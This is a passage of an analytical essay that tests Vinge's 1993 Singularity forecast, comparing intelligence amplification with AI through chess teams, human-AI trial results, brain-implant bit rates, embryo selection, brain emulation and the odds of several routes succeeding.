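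The argument that amplification is easier is convincing for the first steps. A calculator is far easier to build than an artificial mathematician, and it makes a human mathematician more productive straight away. But superhuman intelligence is far beyond a mathematician with a calculator, and the brain did not evolve to be upgraded. Even with a very fast computer, a person still reads at a few hundred words a minute and can keep only a few things in mind at once.

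The other half of the comparison has held up badly, because developers trained today's language models without first working out what people really are. They got their own head start from human evolution and culture by training the models on an enormous amount of human writing. Vinge was right that it is easier to build on human intelligence than to start from nothing, but AI developers found a way to build on it too.

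Vinge suggested several projects that would take on special significance if people thought of them as intelligence amplification (IA). One was software for "hill-climbing" problems, in which a program looks for the best solution through small improvements. Good displays and controls would let a person's intuition guide the search. Others were art made by merging human and machine skills, decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it, and networks that make a group more effective than its members. He wanted chess tournaments to admit human-computer teams because he thought this could help IA research as much as admitting computers had helped AI. He also listed direct connections to nerves and the brain, which raise medical problems.

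Vinge thought the Internet was progressing fastest of all and might bring about the Singularity first. He believed the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity without Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups where system administrators helped one another. He also wanted interfaces that did not tie people to a desk, and noted that companies were already working hard on them for commercial reasons.

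Those two projects succeeded beyond what anyone could reasonably have expected in 1993. Billions of people now carry a networked computer, and it has changed how they find things out, but few would say it has made them superhumanly intelligent. This is some evidence that the path to superhuman intelligence is longer than Vinge's phrase "a much easier road" suggests. It doesn't refute him, because he presented the projects as advances along that path and never promised that any one of them would be enough.

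Vinge had also hoped that amplifying human intelligence would turn out to be clearly safer than building AI, but he was disappointed. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified human one.

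### Why better tools did not produce better thinkers

In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated a system built on his ideas, with a mouse, on-screen text and graphics, and interactive editing, when most people who used a computer directly did so through a teletype. Alan Kay, then a graduate student, had seen an earlier presentation in 1967 and was deeply impressed. He later led a group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto that wanted to give everyone, including children, a personal computer to think with.

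Kay writes in *The Early History Of Smalltalk* that his group built an experimental personal computer, the Interim Dynabook, and a programming language for it called Smalltalk. By the mid-1970s the machine had overlapping windows, animation and a system for capturing music as someone played it. In the group's first lessons, children drew pictures on the screen but did little else. Then Adele Goldberg, a colleague who had taught children, began with a short working program for a box that could turn and grow, and let the children change it. They were soon writing their own tools. A twelve-year-old wrote a painting program, and a fifteen-year-old wrote one for designing circuits.

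Kay later called this a case of "early success syndrome". The children's achievements were real, he wrote, but less general than his group had thought. The children came from Palo Alto schools, which he called hardly an average background. He had always cared most about personal computing as "an amplifier for human reach", and two decades after those experiments he wrote that "we haven't got there yet".

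In 1992, the computer scientist Maarten van Emden urged AI researchers to turn to intelligence amplification (IA). In an undated essay, *IA or AI?*, he asked what had gone wrong and concluded that, for both Engelbart and Kay, building the tool was easier than finding out how to think better with it. Engelbart's group expected great intellectual feats after the 1968 demonstration, but floundered. Notebook computers eventually became as small as Kay had imagined, but people used them for Microsoft Office.

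Van Emden's explanation is that people had misunderstood their favourite precedents, writing and printing. The earliest surviving texts include tax records and government regulations on clay tablets. Plato's books are far more sophisticated, and he attributed most of the difference to the culture that had grown up around writing. François Viète's algebra did not appear until the late sixteenth century, and Leibniz's notation for calculus took another hundred years, although both needed only ink and paper. Printing likewise depended on editors, libraries and scholarly journals for much of its power. He compared the advocates of IA, himself included, to hikers who see an Alpine peak clearly at breakfast and expect to climb it and be back by lunch.

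Van Emden was somewhat unfair to Engelbart and Kay. He said they had no appreciation of this culture, but Engelbart had included language, methods and training in his system from the start. Engelbart's mistake was to think that a research programme could develop them quickly. Kay was still using Smalltalk in his work with children in the 1990s, although the essay claims he was "heard of no more" after 1975. Van Emden also offers no measure of how much better people think with computers, and an accountant who can test a hundred versions of a budget in an afternoon has surely gained something.

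His explanation is still plausible, and it casts doubt on Vinge's date. If people need new notations, methods and schooling before a tool makes them much cleverer, IA will advance only as fast as culture changes, however fast the hardware improves. Each generation also has to learn these things again, whereas a developer who has trained one good program can copy it in minutes. This advantage of unaided AI can outweigh the head start evolution gave people.

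### Brooks's bet

Brooks was much more confident about IA. In his 1994 lecture he summed up his view as "IA > AI", claiming that at any given level of technology, "a machine and a mind can beat a mind-imitating machine working by itself". He expected that a computer might someday beat the world chess champion. If it did, he wanted to give the champion a powerful chess tool for a rematch, and he said he would bet on the champion.

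He thought the original goals of AI had sent computer science in the wrong direction, and that the connection between people and computers had received only a small fraction of the attention given to AI. He considered computer graphics the best way to get information into someone's head, because we take in the most information through sight. For getting information from people into computers, he favoured speech and pointing over typing. His laboratory had built displays that let chemists feel the forces between molecules, and these displays made working out how two molecules fit together up to twice as fast.

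That result compares a chemist who has the tool with one who doesn't. It is good evidence that IA helps people, but testing Brooks's thesis requires comparing the team of person and machine with the machine working alone. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because in 1994 a computer couldn't do most intellectual work alone, so a team that beat the person also beat the machine. Once a machine is better than the person, the team can do much better than the person and still do worse than the machine.

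Brooks could be wrong even though the team can always accept the machine's answer, because the person has to know when to accept it. Suppose someone reviews every answer the machine gives, corrects half of its mistakes, and wrongly overrules 3 per cent of its correct answers. The table shows how often the final answer is right.

| Machine alone | Machine and reviewer |
|---|---|
| 70% | 82.9% |
| 80% | 87.6% |
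| 90% | 92.3% |
| 99% | 96.5% |

The reviewer greatly improves a mediocre machine's answers but makes an excellent machine's answers worse, and the change comes when the machine is right about 94 per cent of the time. The reviewer's skill stays the same, but a better machine leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. In practice, people may learn to interfere less as machines improve, but the remaining mistakes may be the hardest to notice. The phrase "at any given level" looks like the weakest part of Brooks's thesis, because it requires people to keep getting better at knowing when to trust the machine.

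### What happened in chess

Deep Blue beat Kasparov three years after the lecture. IBM then retired the machine, so nobody could hold the match Brooks had proposed. In June 1998, Kasparov tried something similar, called Advanced Chess, in León, Spain. He played Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, and each man could consult a computer during the game. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had won 4–0 a month earlier in rapid chess without computers.

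Kasparov explained in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. So the same tool apparently helped his opponent more than it helped him, although six games are too few to be sure. The match did not test Brooks's thesis, because neither side was a machine playing alone.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. According to Kasparov, teams of people and computers did better than even the strongest machines, and the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament with three computers, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their success to their skill in directing the programs to examine positions deeply.

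This is good evidence for Brooks and even better evidence for Engelbart, because the winners' method mattered more than their talent for chess. But it is only one tournament, and it isn't evidence about later programs. Today a world champion has almost no chance of winning a match against a good chess program on a laptop, so a human partner will rarely see something the program missed.

People still team up with chess programs in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move and the main international federation allows computers. They can choose which openings to investigate, compare the advice of several programs, and decide which positions deserve more computing time. At the highest level, nearly all games now end in a draw. These draws don't prove that people contribute nothing, since perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw anyway, and they don't directly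 compare teams with programs playing alone. But Brooks said that the team would beat the machine, and top-level chess no longer provides clear evidence of this. If people no longer contribute at that level, Licklider's interim in chess ended at least eight years after Deep Blue's victory.

### Teams outside chess

Chess may be a special case, since it has fixed rules and a definite result. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on many other tasks. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

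The average doesn't quite test Brooks's thesis, because if people are better than the machine at some task, a team could do worse than the people and still beat the machine, as he predicted. Separating the cases is more useful. When people were better than the AI, combining them tended to produce a team that was better than either, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse. One would expect this pattern if reviewers can't reliably tell when to overrule the machine, and it counts against a thesis that is supposed to hold at every level of technology.

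Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams did relatively better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, but they had far fewer experiments on creative work. Most of the AI systems they covered are also very old by now, so the review is best read as a history of a period when people were still better at many of the tasks.

Later trials have given mixed results even on the easier question of whether AI helps people. In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported on a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Software marked suspicious areas on the X-rays and sorted them by risk, so that only the high-risk ones went to two radiologists. This method found more cancers than the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every X-ray, and it greatly reduced the radiologists' work. It is a clear success for IA by Engelbart's standard, because the researchers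 changed the procedure along with the tool. The trial did not test Brooks's thesis, because it had no group in which the software made the decisions alone.

Sida Peng and colleagues found in 2023 that programmers finished a set task much faster with an AI assistant, but a later trial had the opposite result. In early 2025, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, studied experienced programmers working on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers took longer when they could, but believed afterwards that AI had made them faster. The trial is a reason not to rely on people's own impressions of how much a tool amplifies them, but it is out of date as a measure of the tools. METR reported in February 2026 that a follow-up had run into trouble because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and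 it thought that AI was probably speeding them up by then.

A trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, comes closer to testing Brooks's claim. They gave members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some people could consult a language model, while others used whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in nearly every case. People who consulted the same models named one far less often, and no more often than people in the other group. Some left important details out of their questions, and others did not pick the right suggestion out of the reply.

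The team in this trial did worse than the machine alone and no better than the person alone. The trial is not a fair test of Brooks's bet, because he wanted a world champion with a purpose-built tool, and these were untrained people using a general chatbot. A doctor would have known which details to mention. The models were also from 2024. But much of the models' knowledge was lost in the exchange with users, which fits Brooks's warning that the hardest part of communication is "the last four inches", meaning getting information into and out of a person's head.

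None of these experiments tested whether computers can help people with problems they cannot yet formulate, which Licklider considered one of the main aims of the partnership. He quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré's remark that the real question is "What is the question?" In the experiments, the researchers chose the task and decided what would count as success, so the participants only had to find answers. People may still add a great deal to formulating problems, even in fields where machines answer better alone, but it is hard to design a trial that would measure this. Licklider predicted cautiously that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". A person who only sets goals is like the user of Ashby's amplifier, who says what he wants and leaves the machine to find it.

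## How far can brains be linked to computers or altered biologically?

Connecting a machine directly to the brain could reduce how much of the machine's knowledge is lost in its exchange with people. A brain–computer interface makes this connection with electrodes that record from nerve cells or stimulate them. In 1993 Vinge thought such links were feasible at low data rates. He argued that people learn so flexibly that engineers might not have to choose the target neurons precisely. He wrote that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick items from menus.

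Vinge was much less hopeful about fast links. The optic nerve might take about a million bits per second, but engineers would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. The link would also use up the channel that the eyes need. Vinge called adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones "vastly more intractable." The brain's visual areas develop around signals from the eyes, and an adult brain has no similar area developed for signals from a computer. He suggested placing the electrodes while an embryo's brain was still forming, starting with animals, and expected no intelligence amplification from the first years of such experiments.

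The history of retinal implants supports his caution. In some forms of blindness, the light-sensing cells die but the cells that send signals to the brain survive. Several companies implanted electrodes to stimulate those surviving cells with signals from a video camera. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reported that after decades of effort, all the patients were still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business.

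A newer device, a light-powered chip placed under the retina, has done better. In 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues reported that it helped most of the patients who completed their trial read more letters on an eye chart. The chip stimulates cells at an earlier stage in the visual pathway and relies on the retina's surviving circuits to process the signals, so its designers needed less of the detailed knowledge that Vinge had in mind. But its users still see far worse than people with healthy eyes.

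### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, doubt that, even with all these problems solved, a healthy person would gain much from a faster link, because they estimate that people act at only about 10 bits per second. To get this figure, they count the possible actions a person chooses among in a given time and ignore variation that makes no difference to the task.

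A very good typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character carries about one bit of information, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. That comes to about 10 bits per second. Hitting a key harder adds no information, because it doesn't change the text. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random characters, which they can't predict.

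Slow fingers might limit a typist's speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. Tommy Cherry studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and then needed only slightly longer to solve it. If hands were much slower than minds, solving the cube should have taken far longer than studying it.

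The table gives some of their other figures.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Following a talk in English | 13 |
| Memorizing a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

The senses take in far more. One colour-sensing cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has about six million of these cells, which together can transmit roughly 1.6 billion bits per second. The brain therefore uses about one bit in every hundred million it receives, and Zheng and Meister say nobody has explained why.

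Ten bits per second is a slight simplification, since some of the figures in the table are three to five times higher. The figures vary partly because they were calculated differently. The figure for following a talk assumes one bit per character, which fully accounts for how predictable English is, while the figure for 17 languages accounts for predictability less fully. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describes the bottleneck more cautiously as less than 50 bits per second. The difference hardly matters for judging Vinge's forecast, because even the rate he called low, 100 bits per second, is higher than any in the table.

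Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly because he thinks people have "a bandwidth problem" and need a fast link to computers to keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest he use a telephone instead. They think people feel richer inside than they can express because people could do any of a thousand things in the next second, and mistake this for being able to do them all at once. People seem to follow one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although weighing them all together would give them a huge advantage.

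### What the estimate leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told The New York Times (2024). In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a commentary in *Nature Neuroscience*, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". Angle's company, the implant maker Paradromics, raises a similar objection. Its paper *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* argues that one can dismiss fast implants only by assuming that 10 bits per second captures everything. Paradromics sells such implants, but the point is sound for robotic legs, which have to keep their owners upright.

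This objection is weaker for intelligence, because better balance doesn't make someone a better physicist. Sauerbrei himself called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

Implants may also need to record far more than 10 bits per second to get 10 useful ones. Each electrode picks up a noisy sample of a few cells' activity, so more electrodes help a computer guess what the person intends. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, therefore distinguishes between how much an interface can record, how much a computer can decode, and how much the person means to express. Adding electrodes directly increases how much is recorded and, up to a point, how much can be decoded. How much the person means to express depends increasingly on how fast they decide what to say.

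A computer could avoid this by reading thoughts before the person had settled on them. But a word active in the brain may be one of several candidates, or one the person has decided to suppress. The person therefore has to confirm which words to send, which takes time. Good prediction reduces the number of confirmations, much as a phone's suggestions save typing, so Jiang expects real gains at first and smaller ones later.

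All the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that never reaches the hands or mouth. Jiang accepts this but thinks an enormously faster stream is unlikely, because brains evolved to control bodies. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, while their electrical rhythms kept similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles may set the pace of these rhythms, since their basic proteins are much the same in all mammals. This evidence is suggestive at most, because a brain's rhythms don't measure how fast it thinks.

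More basically, bits per second don't measure intelligence. A physicist writing down a new equation produces no more bits than a student copying it out. Someone could become far more intelligent and still produce 10 bits per second, by expressing better ideas at the same rate. The estimate therefore doesn't show that intelligence amplification will fail, but it removes Musk's reason for expecting a faster connection to achieve it. To make its user much more intelligent, an implant would have to take part in the thinking, perhaps by supplying a second line of thought alongside the first. That would be a version of the extra channel that Vinge considered so hard to add, and nobody has a design for one.

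Some enthusiasts hope to transfer ready-made abilities from a computer to the brain. Jiang argues that this will not work for physical skills. If engineers copied the activity of a pianist's brain into another person's, the copied activity would have to fit that person's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes. Learning to ride a bicycle likewise means making errors, feeling them and correcting them until brain and body work together. Brain stimulation might speed up this practice but not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write purely factual knowledge into the brain, which would be more relevant to superhuman intelligence.

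### Speech by 2020?

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt Technical University, used brain–computer interfaces as an example of careless forecasting. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) reported that people could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. A 2002 report from the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce had proposed using it instead of speech where speed was a priority.

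Two data points can support very different forecasts. If the rate had kept rising by the same amount each year, people would have reached about 22 letters a minute in 2020. If it had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, they would have matched a speaker's 800 letters a minute by about 2013 and far exceeded it by 2020. The enthusiasts' date falls between these two projections, so they must have expected progress to slow somewhat or simply picked a round number.

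The table compares later implant results, as given by Zheng and Meister, with healthy people's performance. Five letters count as one word.

| Method | Words a minute |
|---|---|
| Interface in 2006, according to Nordmann | 1 |
| Implant that decodes imagined handwriting, 2021 | 18 |
| Implant that decodes attempted speech, 2023 | 62 |
| Very good typist | 120 |
| Speaker giving a talk | 160 |

The forecast failed, since a year after the deadline the handwriting implant ran at about a ninth of the speed of speech. But the enthusiasts were less wrong than Nordmann's scorn suggests. From 2006 to 2023 implant speeds rose 62-fold, doubling about every three years, and at that pace implants would match a speaker in about 2027. This is only a rough estimate, because the results come from different patients and methods. Accuracy matters too. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported an implant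 that let a man with motor neurone disease converse with very few errors, though more slowly than 62 words a minute.

Nordmann's other objection is weaker now. He thought forecasters had ignored the "great concentration" needed to send each bit, and that reducing this effort would require much more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. The speech implants work without that knowledge. Their users simply try to speak, and a computer trained on examples matches the activity in the part of the brain that controls movement to the sounds they are attempting.

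Paralysed people who use speech implants can tire from trying to speak. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, found that silently imagined words also produce patterns in the motor cortex that a computer can decode. Using these patterns could make the implants less tiring, but it also raises the worry that they might reveal private thoughts.

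These devices restore an ability that their users have lost, and their success doesn't show that implants can take anyone beyond the normal level. Sixty-two words a minute is an enormous gain for a person who can't speak, but ordinary speech is more than twice as fast and requires no surgery. An implant that decodes attempted speech also can't produce words faster than its user attempts to say them. The curve's rise so far, however steady, therefore gives no reason to expect progress past the speed of speech.

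Devices outside the skull avoid surgery but are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a headband that picks up signals from the forehead. People using it to move a pointer achieved less than half a bit per second, compared with about 5 or 6 with an ordinary mouse.

### Choosing among embryos

Vinge's fourth route was to improve the human intellect through biology. The method closest to use is embryo selection. In IVF, doctors fertilize several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can test a few cells from each embryo and rank the embryos by their genes before doctors transfer one or two to the womb.

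Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, nearly all very slightly. To find them, researchers compare the DNA of large numbers of people with their test results or years of schooling. Adding up the estimated effects of all the variants a person or embryo carries gives a polygenic score. Some clinics already sell such tests, but according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, they are not part of standard care, and professional societies have warned that the tests are not ready for it.

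*Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* names two limits that are easy to put into numbers: the scores predict poorly, and sibling embryos don't differ much. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, meaning that about two-thirds of people score within 15 points of the average. Suppose a polygenic score accounts for a share *s* of the variation in IQ. Embryos from the same parents have about half the genetic variation of unrelated people, so selecting the top-scoring embryo raises the expected IQ by

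gain = *k* × 15 × √(*s*/2),

where *k* is how far the best of the batch usually stands above the batch's average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The results, in IQ points, are as follows.

| Variation the score accounts for | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

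The percentages are illustrative. A score that reached 50 per cent would have to capture most of the genetic influence on IQ. Each additional embryo adds less than the one before. Going from ten to a hundred increases the gain by only about 60 per cent, and IVF rarely produces close to a hundred.

The formula also overestimates the benefit of selection. It assumes that every embryo would lead to a birth, but many fail. It also assumes that scores predict differences between siblings as well as differences between strangers, which they usually don't. Some variants are associated with high test results only because the parents who carry them bring up their children differently. Siblings share that upbringing, so this part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between them. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* found a similar weakness in scores for breast cancer,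 where the differences between embryos were usually modest.

Other researchers have been equally unenthusiastic. Ehud Karavani and colleagues titled their 2019 paper *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. In *What's the use?* (2021), Fletcher, Wu and Lu discussed a theoretical model of screening for disease and concluded that selecting on traits that depend on many genes has few benefits.

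If every child in a population gained just four IQ points, the number scoring above 145 would more than double, assuming that scores follow the usual bell curve. This is the strongest argument for using embryo selection to speed up research, though nearly all parents would have to use IVF. But it would produce more people like today's best thinkers, while superhuman intelligence means exceeding them. Even the largest gain in the table would leave an average child far below that level.

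Embryo selection also takes a generation to produce results. A child conceived in 2026 will probably not start a research career until about 2050. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it would grow about 100,000-fold in 25 years. To produce adult researchers by 2030, the end of Vinge's range, parents would have had to select embryos by about 2005, when nobody had a useful genetic score for intelligence. Vinge's proposal to grow electrodes into a developing brain has the same drawback.

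### Repeated selection and gene editing

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed a way to avoid some of this delay in their 2014 paper *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. Scientists would turn stem cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, then combine these to make new embryos. They could then select again without waiting for anyone to grow up. If each round added four IQ points, ten rounds would in theory add forty, and several rounds might fit into a few years.

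Researchers have bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but the technique is still experimental in humans. Even if it worked, the gains would probably shrink over successive generations. Many of the variants in a polygenic score have no effect but tend to lie near others that do. Each new generation shuffles the DNA and separates some of these neighbours, so the score becomes less reliable unless researchers identify the variants that have the effect. After several rounds, the embryos would also carry combinations of genes that no living person has, so nobody could check the predictions against real people. The final embryo would still need years to grow into an adult.

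Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so it would not be limited to the variants the parents have. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had targeted a single gene and still failed to reproduce the natural variant he was trying to copy. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

Raising intelligence would take far more edits, because each variant contributes so little. If each edit had a 99 per cent chance of working without damage, the chance that a hundred would all succeed would be only about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per edit, it would be about 90 per cent. Better tools could therefore make a great difference, but researchers would still need to know which variants to edit. Selection can use variants that are merely correlated with higher intelligence, whereas editing a variant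 helps only if that variant causes it.

Some proponents would rather edit the brains of adults than wait for a new generation. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated an infant, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor made specially to correct one mutation in his liver cells. The brain is much harder to reach, because the particles that carry such editors collect in the liver and mostly don't pass from the blood into the brain. Many of the relevant variants probably also act while the brain is developing, in which case changing them in an adult would come too late.

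## If every route is hard, does having several routes help?

A sceptic can say that nobody has a theory of intelligence detailed enough to write a program that thinks, or knows enough about how the brain thinks to make it think better. The same missing knowledge would then block both AI and the amplification of human intelligence, and Vinge's four routes would give little more reason for confidence than a single route.

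Sceptics have an easier case to make if one objection applies to every route. Someone who thinks intelligence is too complicated for people to understand can use that argument against both AI and implants, rather than arguing separately that software is brittle and that brain surgery is dangerous.

Billy Brown made a similar argument in a September 1999 mailing-list message, which Leitl (1999) quoted and answered in *RE: Singularity?*. Brown thought the future depended on how complicated intelligence was. If it was "staggeringly complex" and people could not interpret its workings, AI would advance slowly and human enhancement would also arrive fairly slowly. If comprehensible programming techniques were enough, an AI could understand itself and improve too fast for people to keep up. He thought the slow future somewhat more likely. Unlike the sceptic, he expected complexity to delay both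 approaches but not prevent them from succeeding.

Eugene Leitl replied that evolution had produced minds without understanding anything. He wanted to start with simple programs that could evolve, then speed up the competition among them. He expected that nobody would ever write a mind by hand. He thought enhancing people, beyond giving them wearable computers, would be harder than AI, because a worthwhile improvement would require being able to copy a whole brain into a computer.

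Leitl had suggested breeding programs, whereas developers got today's AI systems by training neural networks. But he was right that they could make great progress without first finding a theory of intelligence, and this progress is the best evidence against the sceptic's argument. A sceptic can still make the much smaller claim that a theory will be necessary for whatever such systems lack.

### "We can cheat"

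Yudkowsky had made a broader reply in the 1998 discussion. He answered the question of whether people could really program an AI equal to a human with, "We can cheat." The first AI would not have to equal a person if it could improve itself, he argued, just as an acorn doesn't have to be a tree. Builders could borrow from human DNA, watch brains develop, or use human neurons as parts. If ordinary people were still not clever enough, neurosurgeons might be able to make some people clever enough. In that case, IA would be a way to reach AI, and success at either would help with the other.

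Yudkowsky (1998) was also optimistic about enhancing people, claiming in *Singularity Analysis* that human intelligence "isn't all that hard to enhance". He proposed adding neurons to one of the brain's specialized areas and letting normal development wire them up. He thought development could cope with at least twice the usual number. He argued that evolution had not already done this because neurons need a lot of food, but that people with plenty to eat could meet that need. Engineers would not need to understand the brain, because they would rely on a process that already works. However, he admitted that the claim would be hard to prove without further experiments, and that nobody knew how the brain's wiring process worked.

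Embryo selection also avoids the problem, since researchers can use genetic variants without knowing what most of them do in the brain. Some forms of IA therefore don't require a theory of the brain, although the gains from embryo selection are small and slow.

The difficulty of experimenting on humans is a more serious obstacle. A computer can test huge numbers of small changes to a network, but an experiment on a human brain may injure somebody, and one on an embryo takes about twenty years. Lack of understanding is therefore a much greater handicap for IA than for AI. This difference weakens the sceptic's claim that one obstacle blocks every route, but it is also a reason to give the biological routes lower odds.

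### Copying a brain

Brain emulation, often called uploading, means running a copy of a particular brain on a computer. Researchers would scan the brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, learn how each type of cell responds to signals, and use a computer to calculate what all the cells do together. An accurate copy would think as the original did, even if nobody could explain why that arrangement of cells produces thought.

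In 1998 Bostrom treated brain emulation as a fallback. He expected nanotechnology, by which he meant building machines molecule by molecule, to provide computers more powerful than the brain. Programmers would then probably develop the software fairly soon, using methods such as neural networks. If the software proved very hard to develop, they could copy outstanding human brains and run the copies faster. The Singularity would be delayed only if both approaches failed.

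Hanson told the mailing list that Vinge had disavowed this analysis. In the message that Hanson forwarded five days later, Vinge denied having dismissed it and said that uploading "sidesteps most people's impossibility arguments".

He was right to say "most". Dreyfus's objection to hand-written rules would not apply to an emulation, because nobody would have to write down the rules of common sense to make one. Searle would deny that the copy understood anything, but it could still do the original's work. Penrose's objection would still apply in full, because an emulation is a program. If neurons use a process no computer can imitate, the copy will not think like the original.

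Emulation also requires some understanding of how the brain works. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not everything about how one affects another or how the connections change with learning. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but the diagram alone has never been enough to reproduce the worm's behaviour. In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many.

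Better scanners could close that gap and still not show which details of a cell a simulation can leave out. If the minority at Thinking Machines was right and a lot of computing happens inside each neuron, an emulation would need a much finer scan and a far more powerful computer. Still, finding out how neurons behave is more manageable than finding out what intelligence is, because biologists can test their answers one cell at a time.

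Vinge thought that emulation in its most conservative form would give only weak superhumanity. A person running a thousand times faster could do a year's thinking in about nine hours, but would still have the same mind. Such people "would not become much greater within themselves", he wrote, though they would seem superhuman to everyone else. Emulation is therefore a better answer to skeptics who think machines can never match people than to those who doubt that machines can greatly exceed people.

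### What four routes are worth

In 1993 Vinge cited the number of routes as "another reason for having confidence" that superhuman intelligence would come. John Clark made the same point on the mailing list in 1998, writing that "you only need one path to go somewhere." How much extra routes help depends on how closely their chances of success are linked, and invented numbers can show how much difference this makes.

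Suppose each of four routes has a 20 per cent chance of producing superhuman intelligence by some date. If the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 59 per cent. If they can only succeed or fail together, the chance is 20 per cent, the same as for a single route.

Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a shared obstacle blocks all four. If it doesn't, each route has a 40 per cent chance, independently of the others. Each still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now

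0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 44 per cent.

The table gives the result for other obstacles, always keeping each route's overall chance at 20 per cent.

| Chance that the obstacle blocks every route | Chance of each route if it doesn't | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 59% |
| 25% | 27% | 53% |
| 50% | 40% | 44% |
| 75% | 80% | 25% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% |

The several routes on Vinge's list therefore help even if they share an obstacle. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the obstacle blocks them all, four routes still more than double the chance of success that one route gives. But the chance can't rise above 50 per cent, however many routes there are. Ten routes at 20 per cent each would give 89 per cent if they were independent, but just under 50 per cent if they shared the obstacle.

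If the routes are independent, the failure of one doesn't change the chances of the others. But with a 50 per cent chance of a shared obstacle, one failure lowers each remaining route's chance of success from 20 per cent to 15, and three failures lower the last route's chance to about 7. A success raises the chances of the remaining routes, because it shows that the obstacle isn't there. The progress of trained networks is partial evidence of this kind. Even if they aren't superhuman, they make it less likely that a missing theory of intelligence blocks every route.

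Hanson raised a different objection to Clark's argument in the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He complained that discussions of the Singularity turned into lists of possibilities, so nobody examined any one of them closely enough to make progress. A defender can answer criticism of AI by bringing up implants, and criticism of implants by bringing up nanotechnology, without showing that any of them would work. The arithmetic partly supports Hanson. If closer study lowered each route's chance of working from 20 per cent to 5, the chance that at least one of four independent routes would work would be only about 19 per cent.

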